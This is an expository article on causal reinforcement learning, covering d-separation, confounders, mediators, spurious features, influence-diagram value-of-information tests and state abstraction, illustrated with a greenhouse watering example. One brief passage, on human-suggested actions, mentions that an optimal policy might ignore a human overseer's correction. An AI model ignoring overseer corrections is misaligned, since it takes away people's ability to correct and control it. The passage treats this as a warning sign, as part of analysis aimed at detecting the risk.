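# Conditional independence in reinforcement learning: telling mediators, confounders and spurious features apart

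## Causal graphs, conditional independence and the roles a state variable can play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The surroundings then move to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and the goal is to learn a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time.

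A state usually has many measured components, or state variables, such as the moisture of a soil bed, the angle of a robot's joint or the colour of the sky in a camera image. Some influence the reward, while others are only correlated with it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to treat a blue sky as a sign that it can safely accelerate. That habit fails in overcast Seattle, although road curvature and speed matter there just as they did in California.

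Conditional independence helps to sort state variables by role. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, the first carries no further information about the second. Together with a graph of what causes what, this relation shows which variables a policy needs, which a learner must account for when learning from recorded data, and which it should ignore.

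### One step of reinforcement learning as a graph

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first is an input to the mechanism that sets the second. The arrows never form a loop. In a graph of one reinforcement learning step, an arrow runs from the state to the action, because the policy uses the state, and arrows run from both to the reward and the next state. The order of events determines the direction of most of these arrows. The reward and next state come after the action, so they can only be effects of it, as Schulte and Poupart (2024) note in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*.

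The arrow into the action depends on which policy chooses the action. In a log of past decisions, this is the behaviour policy, meaning the human or machine policy that produced the data. A hospital's records, for example, reflect the habits of its physicians, not what a learning program might later recommend.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) stress that an arrow marks only a possible influence, and that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, each of which rules an influence out. The graph also omits the size and sign of every effect. A treatment that raises the chance of recovery and one that lowers it by the same amount can therefore have identical graphs, although the best action is to give the first and withhold the second. When two variables share an unmeasured cause, a dashed two-headed arrow is usually drawn between them.

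### The greenhouse

A small greenhouse has every kind of variable that matters here. A human operator has been deciding each day whether to water, and we treat each day's decision as separate.

| Variable | How it gets its value |
|---|---|
| Weather, W | sunny (W=1) with probability 0.5, otherwise dull (W=0) |
| Watering, A | the operator waters (A=1) with probability 0.8 on sunny days and 0.2 on dull days |
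| Soil moisture afterwards, M | high (M=1) with probability 0.9 after watering and 0.1 without it |
| Growth, Y | good (Y=1) with probability 0.1 + 0.2M + 0.6W |
| Dashboard lamp, L | matches the weather 90% of the time and affects nothing |
| Reward, R | 1 for good growth, minus 0.3 if the operator watered |

The arrows are W → A, W → L, W → Y, A → M and M → Y, plus one each from Y and A into the reward. The behaviour policy is the operator's habit of watering mostly in the sun. Weather has no arrow into soil moisture, which is a simplification, since sun dries soil. Watering has no direct arrow into growth, so it helps the plants only through the soil. No arrow leaves the lamp, because the operator does not use it to decide when to water and covering it would not affect the plants.

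With the graph in hand, the probability of any complete day is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(w, a, m, y, l) = P(w) · P(a | w) · P(m | a) · P(y | m, w) · P(l | w)

The reward needs no factor of its own, because growth and watering fix it completely.

### Conditional independence and three patterns

Formally, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if

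P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Y = y | Z = z)

for every y and for every pair of values x and z that can occur together. The relation is symmetric, so Y then adds nothing about X either. The lamp and the watering are an example. On a sunny day the lamp indicates sun with probability 0.9 whether or not the operator watered, and on a dull day with probability 0.1, again whether or not the operator watered. Given the weather, then, the two are independent. Without the weather they are not: a lamp that indicates sun makes a sunny day more likely, and with it a watered bed.

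Conditioning can remove a dependence, as it does here, or create one, depending on how the arrows meet at the middle variable. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), which compares ideal with human causal reasoning, uses the three standard arrangements.

In a **chain**, X → Z → Y, X affects Y through Z. X and Y are normally dependent, and conditioning on Z removes the dependence. *D-separation for applied researchers* (Hartwig, Feeney and Davies, 2025) uses the example of childhood nutrition, which affects height, which affects whether a person plays basketball. If that is the only connection, nutrition doesn't help predict who plays among people of equal height. In the greenhouse, watering affects growth through soil moisture (A → M → Y), and comparing days with equal soil moisture blocks this path.

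In a **fork**, X ← Z → Y, Z is a common cause of X and Y. X and Y are normally dependent, and conditioning on Z removes the dependence. For example, the weather affects both what the lamp indicates and how well the plants grow. Over the whole year, the plants grow better on days when the lamp indicates sun. Among sunny days alone, they grow equally well whether the lamp is right or wrong.

**Collider, X → Z ← Y.** Z is a common effect of X and Y, and the rule reverses. X and Y are independent until we condition on Z, which generally makes them dependent. Hartwig and colleagues illustrate this with two fair coins and a count of heads. The coins are independent, but among the throws with exactly one head, the first coin determines the second. Selecting on a consequence of the collider has a similar effect. Sex and nutrition both affect height and may be unrelated in the population, yet among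 basketball players, who are taller than average, the women are more likely than the men to have been well nourished.

Growth is a collider between soil moisture and weather because both affect it. If a coin toss decided the watering, moisture and weather would be independent. They would become dependent in a dataset that kept only days of good growth, because dry soil on such a day would make sun a more likely explanation for the growth. Some reinforcement learning methods make the same kind of selection by training a policy on actions that preceded success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier findings that policies conditioned on very high returns may "count on luck", favouring chance outcomes over reliable choices. One possible explanation is the collider pattern, since the action and chance both affect the return. The paper attributes the failures to a mismatch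 between the criterion of success and the objective used for evaluation.

In both the chain and the fork, the two ends are dependent but become independent given the middle variable. Observations of the three variables alone, however many there are, therefore cannot show whether the middle one transmits an effect between the ends or causes both. Telling these apart requires other information, which in reinforcement learning is often the order of events. The weather precedes the decision to water, so watering cannot have caused it, and the moisture reading comes afterwards, so it cannot have caused the watering.

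### d-separation

Most graphs connect two variables by several paths at once. The rule that combines the three patterns is d-separation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A path is a sequence of arrows, followed in either direction, that visits no variable twice. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
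2. the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it causes, directly or indirectly, is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the graph.

Three paths connect watering (A) and growth (Y): A → M → Y through soil moisture, A ← W → Y through the weather, and A → R ← Y through the reward. Without conditioning, the first two are open and the collider at R blocks the third. Conditioning on the weather leaves only the soil path open, while conditioning on soil moisture leaves only the weather path, which carries no effect of watering on growth. Conditioning on both leaves all three paths blocked, so Y ⊥ A | {M, W}. Bareinboim and colleagues reach the same independence in a graph with the same two open paths. Watering also lowers the reward by 0.3 whatever the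 plants do, so a direct arrow runs from A to R and no conditioning set can separate them.

Every path from the lamp (L) begins L ← W and continues along another arrow out of the weather (W), so the weather is always the middle of a fork. Conditioning on the weather blocks all of these paths, and the lamp then carries no information about growth or reward.

The theorem is weaker in the other direction. If Z fails to separate X and Y, the two are dependent given Z in at least one distribution compatible with the graph, but not necessarily in the one at hand, since effects along different paths can cancel. In an inventory example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop's daily profit depends on the stock level, the manager's order, an unrecorded human error and price fluctuations. The error also affects the order, in such a way that stock, order and error cancel out of the profit. The average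 recorded profit is 0.1 for all four combinations of stock and order, so neither variable predicts profit even though both cause it.

All of these readings also assume that the graph is correct. Hartwig and colleagues call this the method's most important limitation, because the rules only help interpret the graph, and in real applications the graph itself is nearly always open to debate.

### Seeing and doing

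The shop's records describe what happens when this manager places an order. An agent that is about to take over needs to know what would happen if it placed the order itself. The do-operator expresses the difference. P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of Y in the cases where A happened to equal a, while P(Y | do(A = a)) is its distribution when someone sets A to a from outside. On the graph, the operation deletes every arrow into A and leaves all other mechanisms alone. In the greenhouse product it strikes out the one factor that describes the operator:

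P(w, m, y, l | do(A = a)) = P(w) · P(m | a) · P(y | m, w) · P(l | w)

The weather keeps its probability of 0.5, whereas the watered days in the operator's log are mostly sunny. The operation can also replace the whole behaviour policy with a new rule that may depend on what the agent observes, rather than fixing A at a constant. An agent makes this replacement when it starts to act.

The two distributions can differ widely. People who visit the doctor are often ill, so P(illness | visit) is high, but sending a person to the doctor does not make that person ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) equals P(illness). In the inventory example, setting the order from outside breaks the cancellation, and average profit becomes 0.82 for two of the four combinations of stock and order and 0.18 for the other two. A policy that chooses the better order at each stock level earns 0.82 a day, compared with the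 manager's 0.1, but the table of recorded averages gives no sign that this improvement is possible.

Records can also make the worse action look better. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, age is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and determines both treatment and recovery. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 and above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below a somewhat lower limit, say 0.3. In the records, nobody recovers after treatment 0, while 37.5% recover after treatment 1. But if physicians gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if they gave everyone treatment 1.

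Causal reinforcement learning builds this distinction into the design of learning agents. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the environment as a structural causal model, meaning a set of mechanisms plus a distribution over background factors. The agent does not see this model and works with a causal graph that captures part of it. They sort the questions an agent can ask into seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened had it acted differently. Reinforcement learning typically deals with doing. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe the causal version as using the effects of interventions wherever ordinary reinforcement learning uses associations, whether to evaluate an action, improve a policy, model the next state or choose features. Their survey divides the work into causal representation learning, counterfactual policy learning, offline learning from confounded data, transfer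 between environments, and explainability.

Researchers disagree about how much of reinforcement learning needs these causal tools. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) argue that an agent learning online, from its own actions, mostly does not need them to estimate the effects of those actions. Such an agent has access to everything its choices depended on, so no hidden common cause can link action and reward, and P(R | A, S) already equals P(R | do(A), S). In their example, a hockey player's health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. A player who knows about an injury can learn from these shots without bias, but a coach who doesn't know about it can't. Recorded data also avoid this confounding if the learner observes everything the original actor did, as when AlphaGo first learned from the games of Go masters.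 According to Schulte and Poupart, confounding becomes a problem when the learner could not itself execute the behaviour policy, which is the policy that generated the data.

That argument seems right for the effect of an action in a fixed environment, but an online agent can still learn to depend on a spurious feature such as the blue sky. For example, an agent that waters the greenhouse itself but never sees the weather directly can learn to depend on the lamp, and its policy will then perform worse when somebody rewires the dashboard.

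### The roles in the greenhouse

The weather is a confounder, a common cause of the action taken in the data and of the outcome. Schulte and Poupart reserve this word for common causes that the learner does not observe, while Bareinboim and colleagues also apply it to observed ones. The wider sense is more convenient here. Soil moisture is a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome. Growth, the outcome of interest, is also a collider between moisture and weather. The lamp is a spurious feature because it predicts reward in the training data but has no causal effect on reward.

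A variable's role depends on the path. On A ← W → Y, the weather (W) is the middle of a fork and growth (Y) is an end point, but on A → M → Y ← W growth is a collider. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026), a formal treatment of these definitions, includes a proof that no variable can be more than one of mediator, confounder and collider on the same path, though a variable can have different roles on different paths. Hartwig and colleagues construct a case in which one variable transmits part of an exposure's effect and is also a collider between two unmeasured causes. Conditioning on it closes the path it mediates but opens the one on which it is a collider, so the analyst has to find another variable to close that second path.

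### Three questions about a variable

A state variable can be "relevant" in at least three senses, and it may be relevant in one sense but not in another.

One question is what the policy must observe to make future decisions, which depends on whether knowing a variable could change the best action. An observation is requisite if the graph does not rule out that it is useful given the other observations. The weather is requisite because it has an arrow into growth, though whether it changes the best action also depends on the model's numerical values. The lamp is not requisite if the agent can see the weather. If the agent cannot, the lamp is the best available evidence about the weather and becomes requisite. A spurious feature can therefore be useful. Soil moisture after watering is not a candidate because the agent cannot observe it before deciding whether to water.

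A learner that works from records also has to decide which variables to adjust for, that is, hold fixed when comparing the recorded actions. This depends on how the behaviour policy chose those actions. In the greenhouse example, the learner has to adjust for the weather because the operator looked at the sky before watering. If the operator had tossed a coin instead, no adjustment would be necessary, even though the plants would still need sun. Sometimes a variable that needs adjustment is missing from the data. In a driving example that Schulte and Poupart take from earlier work, the human demonstrator reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the learner's data contain only the positions and speeds of other cars.

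The remaining question, which variables merely predict growth, is the easiest to answer from data and the least informative about what to do. In the operator's log, weather, soil moisture, watering and the lamp all predict growth, and a learning algorithm trained only to predict accurately does not distinguish them by causal role. Using prediction to answer the other two questions leads to errors. A policy that takes every predictor as an input will include the lamp even when the weather is observed. An analyst who adjusts for every predictor will include soil moisture, and so remove the effect of watering on the plants from the estimate.

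## Which observations one decision needs when the causal graph is known

A controller that takes over the greenhouse has to decide each day whether to water. It could use the weather, the dashboard lamp, both or neither. Designers who know the causal graph can rule out some of these inputs before collecting any data. The method comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in 1981 as a compact way to represent decision problems.

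### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are random variables, decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are the quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a possible influence, as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses.

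In the greenhouse, watering (A) is the decision, the reward (R) is the utility node, and weather, lamp, soil moisture and growth are chance nodes. The diagram omits the operator's watering habit because the controller will replace it. The arrow from weather to watering remains, but it now means only that the controller observes the weather before deciding. A second information link runs from the lamp to watering. Soil moisture has no such link because nobody can read it until after the decision.

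Every information link enlarges the set of policies to search. Two yes-or-no observations distinguish four situations, so the controller has 2⁴ = 16 possible deterministic policies. Removing the lamp leaves four policies, and removing both observations leaves two.

The value of information of an observation is the highest expected utility the agent can reach with the observation minus the highest it can reach without it. This value is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it sees. The graphical test identifies observations whose value is zero whatever the model's parameters are.

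### The test for a requisite observation

Take a single decision D, and let U_D be the utility nodes downstream of it. An observation X is non-requisite, and the agent can drop it, if

X ⊥ U_D | D and the other observations available at D

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. If the graph does not separate them, X is requisite. Only downstream utilities count, because an observation that predicts nothing but rewards the agent cannot change is no help in choosing. Conditioning on D holds the action fixed. Without that, any observation the policy reacts to would look informative, simply because the action depends on it.

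In the greenhouse, the weather and the watering decision together block every path from the lamp to the reward, so the agent can ignore the lamp when making that decision. It still needs to observe the weather, which has a path to the reward through growth.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. A program recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program cannot measure. It has a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based on the step count alone. The step count is requisite because it is evidence about physical activity, but the distance estimate is not, because it adds no information once the step count is known.

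A computer can run the test without listing paths. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013; first published in 1998) uses an imaginary ball that starts at the utility node and can travel along arrows in either direction. An unobserved chance node passes a ball that arrives from a cause on to the node's effects, and a ball that arrives from an effect on to the node's causes and other effects. An observed node stops a ball that arrives from an effect, but sends a ball that arrives from a cause back to all the node's causes. The requisite observations are the ones the ball reaches. In the greenhouse, the ball travels from the reward to growth, and from growth to soil moisture and the weather. The controller observes the weather, so the ball stops there and never reaches the lamp. The running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the graph.

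### Several decisions, and why removal must be repeated

With more than one decision, the test may need to be repeated. Suppose the greenhouse has two shifts. The morning shift sees only the lamp and chooses what to write in a note. The evening shift sees the sky, reads the note and decides whether to water. In the first round, the lamp is requisite for the note, because the note can affect the watering and the lamp is evidence about the weather. The note is not requisite for the watering, since the evening shift already knows the weather. Once the link from the note to the watering decision is removed, the note no longer affects any reward, so the lamp becomes non-requisite too.

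Early versions of the test did not handle such cases fully. According to Everitt and colleagues, Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published a d-separation test in 1998 that allowed several decisions but only one utility node. Shachter's Bayes-ball also covered decisions, but Nielsen and Jensen pointed out in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013, originally from 1999) that it does not correctly determine which part of the past a decision needs. In *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013, also originally from 1999), Shachter traced the problem to an assumption that each decision affects every utility node that later decisions affect. His corrected version goes through the decisions from last to first and, for each decision, starts the ball only from the utility nodes downstream of that decision. In one of his examples, the agent can look back on five variables at its third decision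 but needs only one of them.

*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; originally from 2000) shows that any optimal strategy for the diagram left after repeated removal is also optimal for the original. In a LIMID, or limited memory influence diagram, everything the agent remembers has an explicit link, so forgetting something means deleting a link. In the paper's example with four decisions, the fourth can be made without knowing the first or the third. Once those two links are removed, the third decision affects only one utility node and can also be made without knowing the first. A single pass from the last decision to the first finds every removable link. Other orders may need several passes but produce the same reduced diagram.

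### Soluble diagrams and complete tests

These guarantees hold for soluble diagrams, in which the agent can work out the best rule for a later decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. The test for solubility gives each decision an extra parent that represents the rule used there. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, at each decision, the rules of all earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities downstream of it, given the decision and its observations. An agent that remembers all its past observations and actions always meets this condition.

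Nilsson and Lauritzen illustrate limited memory with a pig breeder who keeps no records. Each month a vet gives a pig an unreliable test for a disease and decides whether to treat it from that month's result alone. The diagram for this problem is not soluble, because the vet cannot find the best rule for one month separately from the others. For example, the vet should give a positive result in the third month more or less weight depending on how readily the pig was treated in the first two.

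A graphical test is sound if every observation it removes is worthless in every model with the same graph. It is complete if every observation it keeps is valuable in at least one such model, so no sound test could remove more without using the model's numerical details. Everitt and colleagues proved both properties for a single decision. In the simplest case of their argument, an agent has to call a coin toss. It earns 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it does not, so the observation is worth 0.5.

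The argument is harder with two decisions. Suppose the agent should copy a coin at the first decision and use the copy at the second, where it earns the reward by matching the coin. If it can also observe the coin at the second decision, it can match it directly and does not need to observe it at the first. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, remove this shortcut by changing the second task. The first decision now determines which of two further random bits the agent observes at the second, where it must name a position and the bit at that position. It earns one point if the bit is right and another if the position matches the coin. It can be sure of the bit only at the position it was shown, so it can be certain of both points only if the first decision copied the coin. By nesting such tasks, van Merwijk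 and colleagues proved that Nilsson and Lauritzen's test is complete for chance nodes in every soluble diagram. Nielsen and Jensen had attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but it assumed that any observation d-connected to the utility must have positive value, which is what had to be proved.

The theorem does not account for the agent's memory of its own decisions. If two decisions jointly determine a reward and the agent can observe the first when making the second, the test keeps the link from the first to the second. The agent gains nothing from this link, because it can choose the best pair of actions in advance.

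The result has uses beyond saving computation. Van Merwijk and colleagues apply it to a setting in which a human suggests an action at every step and an AI system chooses what to do. The suggestion passes the test, so it may carry useful information about the reward. Failing the test would be a warning sign, because some optimal policy ignores a human overseer's correction if it cannot reach the decision through any valuable observation.

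The most powerful test available for insoluble diagrams is a theorem in Lee and Bareinboim's *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020). It is sound, but nobody has shown that it is complete. Carey, Lee and Evans settled part of the question in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024). They start with another coin example, in which the agent observes the coin when making the first decision and observes only that first decision when making the second. The reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. Remembering the first decision adds 0.5 to the expected reward, because that decision can indicate how the coin landed. The diagram is insoluble because what the first decision reveals about the coin depends on the rule used to choose it.

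Lee and Bareinboim's test removes an observation only if several conditions hold. One is that the reward is independent of the rules behind the decisions in question, given those decisions and their remaining observations. Carey and colleagues proved that if this condition fails throughout a diagram, and every link also passes the single-decision test, each observation is valuable in some model. They could not prove the same for the other conditions. In one trial model, the agent could earn 10.99 with a certain observation and at most 10.95 without it. When they added two more decisions to the graph, the agent could earn 11 with or without the observation. Without it, one of the new decisions could flip the other's value whenever the missing bit was 1, and a later decision that saw both could recover the bit by comparing them. A complete test for insoluble diagrams would have to account for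 information passed this way, and Carey and colleagues leave finding such a test as an open problem.

### Choosing what to act on as well as what to observe

So far the agent's actions have been fixed and only its observations in doubt. Lee and Bareinboim let the agent choose both. A policy's scope lists the variables the agent sets and, for each of them, the context, meaning the observations it uses to set it. All other variables keep their natural mechanisms. Their Theorem 1 states that a scope contains nothing redundant exactly when two conditions hold in the graph that the scope produces:

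1. every variable the agent sets has a directed path to the reward;
2. every context variable of an action is d-connected to the reward, given the action's other context variables, after deleting the action from the graph.

Deleting the action does the same job here as conditioning on the decision did in the earlier test.

Theorem 1 concerns policies in general, including bad ones, and an optimal policy may need even fewer observations. Suppose two actions both depend on a coin toss that affects nothing else. Removing the coin may change the reward, because the coin can coordinate the actions, so it is kept under Theorem 1. But an optimal policy doesn't need the coin, because one side must lead to a pair of actions at least as good as the other side does, and the agent can always act as if that side had come up. Lee and Bareinboim's Theorem 2, the test that Carey and colleagues examined,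 covers many such cases.

Their main example has two variables that the agent may set, X₁ and X₂, an observable context C and a reward Y, all binary. The agent cannot see two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, or a disturbance ε that equals 1 with probability 0.2. Writing ⊕ for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ, the natural mechanisms are

X₁ = U₁ ⊕ ε

C = U₁

X₂ = U₂ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ C

Y = 1 if X₂ = U₂ or C = 1, and 0 otherwise.

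| What the agent sets | What it observes | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | 0.9 |
| X₁ and X₂ | C for X₁; C and X₁ for X₂ | 0.75 |
| X₂ only | C | 0.75 |
| X₁ only | C | 1.0 |

If the agent doesn't intervene, X₁ ⊕ C equals ε, so X₂ matches the hidden coin U₂ unless the disturbance occurs. The reward is lost only when ε = 1 and C = 0, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.9. If the agent sets X₂ itself, it has to guess U₂ and is wrong half the time. Half of those errors occur when C = 0 and lose the reward, so the expected reward is 0.75. If the agent sets only X₁ and makes it equal to C, the two cancel in the mechanism for X₂, so X₂ always equals U₂ and the reward is always 1.

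Overriding X₂ reduces the reward because X₂'s natural mechanism responds to U₂, which the agent has no other access to. Similarly, a manager who takes over an experienced employee's decisions loses whatever the employee had noticed but never reported. More control and more observations therefore do not guarantee a better result, although an extra observation can never lower the best attainable reward when the set of actions is fixed.

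Theorem 1 also shows why the second and third rows agree. When the agent sets both variables, X₁ is a redundant context for X₂, because X₁ has no open path to the reward once X₂ is deleted and C is known. Without the link from X₁ to X₂, X₁ no longer affects the reward, so it is redundant as an action too. The remaining policy sets X₂ from C. This policy is worse than setting X₁ in the present model, but the theorem does not establish this, because the same graph permits other models in which the policy is better.

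Lee and Bareinboim show that only two of the 15 possible scopes in this example, setting X₁ from C and setting X₂ from C, can be both optimal and free of redundancy. They then simulated learning agents on the same graph with different mechanisms. An agent that always set both variables never found an optimal policy in 10,000 steps. An agent that tried all 15 scopes found one, and an agent restricted to the two candidates found one sooner.

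### What the weather is worth

The test keeps the weather as an input to the watering decision. With the greenhouse's numbers, however, the controller gains nothing by looking at the sky. By way of the soil, watering adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the probability of good growth, and it costs 0.3. The expected rewards are:

| | Dull day | Sunny day |
|---|---|---|
| Water | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Do not water | 0.12 | 0.72 |

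Not watering is better by 0.14 in either weather, so the best policy is never to water. This policy earns an average reward of 0.42 a day whether or not the controller sees the sky. Sun adds 0.6 to the expected reward of both actions, so seeing the sky cannot change which of them is better. If watering cost only 0.1, the best policy would be to water every day, and seeing the sky would still not increase the reward.

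The graph cannot represent this, because it leaves out the form of each mechanism. Suppose instead that good growth had probability 0.1 on all dull days, 0.4 on sunny days with dry soil and 0.9 on sunny days with moist soil. The arrows would be the same, but watering would gain 0.1 on a sunny day and lose 0.3 on a dull one. The controller should then water only on sunny days. Seeing the weather would be worth 0.05 a day, and seeing only the lamp would be worth 0.03.

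A designer who knows that the effects add up can put that knowledge into the diagram by splitting the reward. Shachter's diagrams allow several utility nodes, which the agent sums, and each may stand for the expected utility given its parents. The obvious split, into growth and the cost of water, does not help, because growth still depends on both the weather and the watering. The split has to follow the additive terms:

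expected reward = (0.1 + 0.2M − 0.3A) + 0.6W

The first node, in brackets, depends on soil moisture and watering, and the second depends only on the weather. The test excludes the second node because watering cannot affect it, and the weather has no open path to the first. The decision needs to observe neither the weather nor the lamp, which leaves only two policies to compare: always water or never water.

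A graph can prove that an observation is useless, but not that it is useful. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overestimate usefulness. They note that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all choices of probabilities, and suggest that a similar result probably holds for the value of information. The greenhouse example suggests otherwise, because an observation can easily help predict the reward without helping to choose the best action. Not watering is better by 0.14 in both kinds of weather, so after any small change to the numbers, including one that makes the effects slightly non-additive, it is still the best action and knowing the weather still has no value.

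Some comparisons of value are still possible without numbers. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh, 2013) ranks variables by the value of knowing them perfectly, using only their positions in the diagram. In the greenhouse, for instance, knowing the lamp's state can never be worth more than knowing the weather, because the lamp gives information about the reward only through the weather.

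Independence in the probability distribution is also less safe to act on than independence in the graph. Shachter describes a contest in which a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Each coin alone is independent of the prize, but together they determine it. When d-separation rules out each of two variables separately, it also rules out the pair. An agent that has to learn the graph from data lacks this guarantee, and would discard both coins if it checked them one at a time.

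## Which variables must be kept over many time steps

So far we have treated each day in the greenhouse separately. Real soil holds water overnight, so today's watering also affects the conditions for tomorrow's decision. To show this, we unroll the graph over time by drawing one copy for each day and adding arrows from one day's variables to the next day's. The greenhouse needs only one new arrow, from yesterday's soil moisture (M_{t−1}) to today's (M_t), and one new number, the 0.9 probability that soil that was moist yesterday is still moist today if nobody waters it.

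| Probability that the soil is moist today | Watered today | Not watered today |
|---|---|---|
| Dry yesterday | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Moist yesterday | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All other numbers stay the same, and each day's weather is independent of the day before.

When the days were separate, the best policy was never to water, because watering reduced the reward by 0.3 and added only 0.16 of growth. Now watering dry soil once adds 0.16 of growth today, 0.128 tomorrow, 0.1024 the day after and so on, for a total of 0.8 if nobody waters again. The best policy is to water whenever yesterday's soil was dry. It earns an average reward of 0.55 a day, compared with 0.50 for never watering and 0.28 for watering every day.

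### The state as a mediator

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the state has the Markov property. Given the current state and action, the reward and the next state are independent of everything that happened earlier:

(R_t, S_{t+1}) ⊥ all earlier states and actions | S_t, A_t

In the unrolled graph, past actions therefore affect future rewards only through the current state, which makes the state a mediator of their effects. In the greenhouse, yesterday's watering affects today's growth only through the soil, along A_{t−1} → M_{t−1} → M_t → Y_t.

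Soil moisture now has two roles. Someone estimating how much yesterday's watering helped the plants should not hold the resulting moisture fixed, because that would hide the effect. But the controller should use the same reading when deciding about today's watering, because the best action depends on it.

If the moisture gauge breaks, the remaining observations no longer form a Markov state, and information from earlier days becomes useful. The controller should remember whether it watered yesterday, since that is evidence about the soil. Yesterday's growth is also evidence, and yesterday's weather helps interpret it, because growth is a collider between soil and weather. Good growth on a dull day is three times as likely with moist soil as with dry soil (0.3 against 0.1), but on a sunny day the ratio is only about 1.3 (0.9 against 0.7). In principle, records from every earlier day help a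 little, though a single gauge reading would make them all unnecessary.

### When two states can be merged

With a working gauge, the controller observes today's weather, the dashboard lamp and yesterday's soil moisture before it chooses an action. These three variables have two values each, so there are eight states. A state abstraction reduces this number by leaving out variables or merging states.

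The strictest common standard for merging is bisimulation, also known as model-irrelevance abstraction. It puts states into groups, and two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G

Here R is the expected reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group G. For each action, merged states must therefore have the same expected immediate reward and the same probability of leading to each group. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper changes the camera image but not the rewards or the movement of the dishes, so states that differ only in the kitchen's wallpaper can share a group.

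In the greenhouse, two states that differ only in the lamp satisfy both conditions. States that differ in weather don't, because sun adds 0.6 to the expected reward. States that differ in yesterday's soil don't either. Bisimulation therefore reduces the eight states to four.

### The ancestors of the reward

Checking every pair of states is impractical when there are many variables. Zhang and colleagues proved that the causal graph directly shows which variables to keep. These are the causal ancestors of the reward, which are the variables that the reward depends on and everything that affects them over any number of time steps. An abstraction that keeps this set S and drops all other variables is a bisimulation.

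An agent must keep the variables that affect future rewards as well as the direct causes of the current one. In CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting the total reward over time also requires their velocities, which affect the next position and angle.

The proof has two steps, one for each condition. Take two states that agree on every variable in S. The reward depends only on variables in S, so the expected rewards are equal. For the next state, the key fact is that a cause of an ancestor is itself an ancestor, so S contains all the causes of its own members. Writing x_S for the values of the variables in S and x′ for the next state, this gives

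P(x′_S | x, a) = f(x_S, a, x′_S)

for some function f that does not involve the dropped variables. Summing over the possible next values of the dropped variables contributes a factor of 1. The two states therefore lead to each group with equal probability.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent observes every variable and that, given the current state, the components of the next state are independent of each other. The greenhouse violates the independence assumption because the lamp depends on the same day's weather. The conclusion still holds because the lamp affects no other variable, so its probabilities still sum to 1. A dropped variable that affected a kept one on the same day would be a problem, which can be fixed by counting the dropped variable as an ancestor.

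The ancestor set is sufficient, but it need not be the smallest description, because it keeps or drops whole variables. If the soil gauge had ten levels and the plants responded only to whether moisture was above the fifth, the ancestor set would keep all ten levels, although a coarser bisimulation could merge them into two groups.

Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much this matters. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions and transition probabilities. In their main example, an electric taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The method first solves the model to find each state's highest achievable probability of avoiding an empty battery. It then searches for minimal conditions on the variables that guarantee a good or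 bad value, such as having some charge left while at the charging station. Finally, it merges states that satisfy the same conditions, even if they differ in exact battery level or in whether a passenger is on board.

Dropping whole variables left the model unchanged in 38% of the benchmarks, because every variable mattered in at least some states. Merging states by conditions kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of the 14 benchmarks compared, but that much compression often reduces performance. Even the best merging method tested, which repeats the search for successive slices of the state space, produced good policies on only 5 of the 14.

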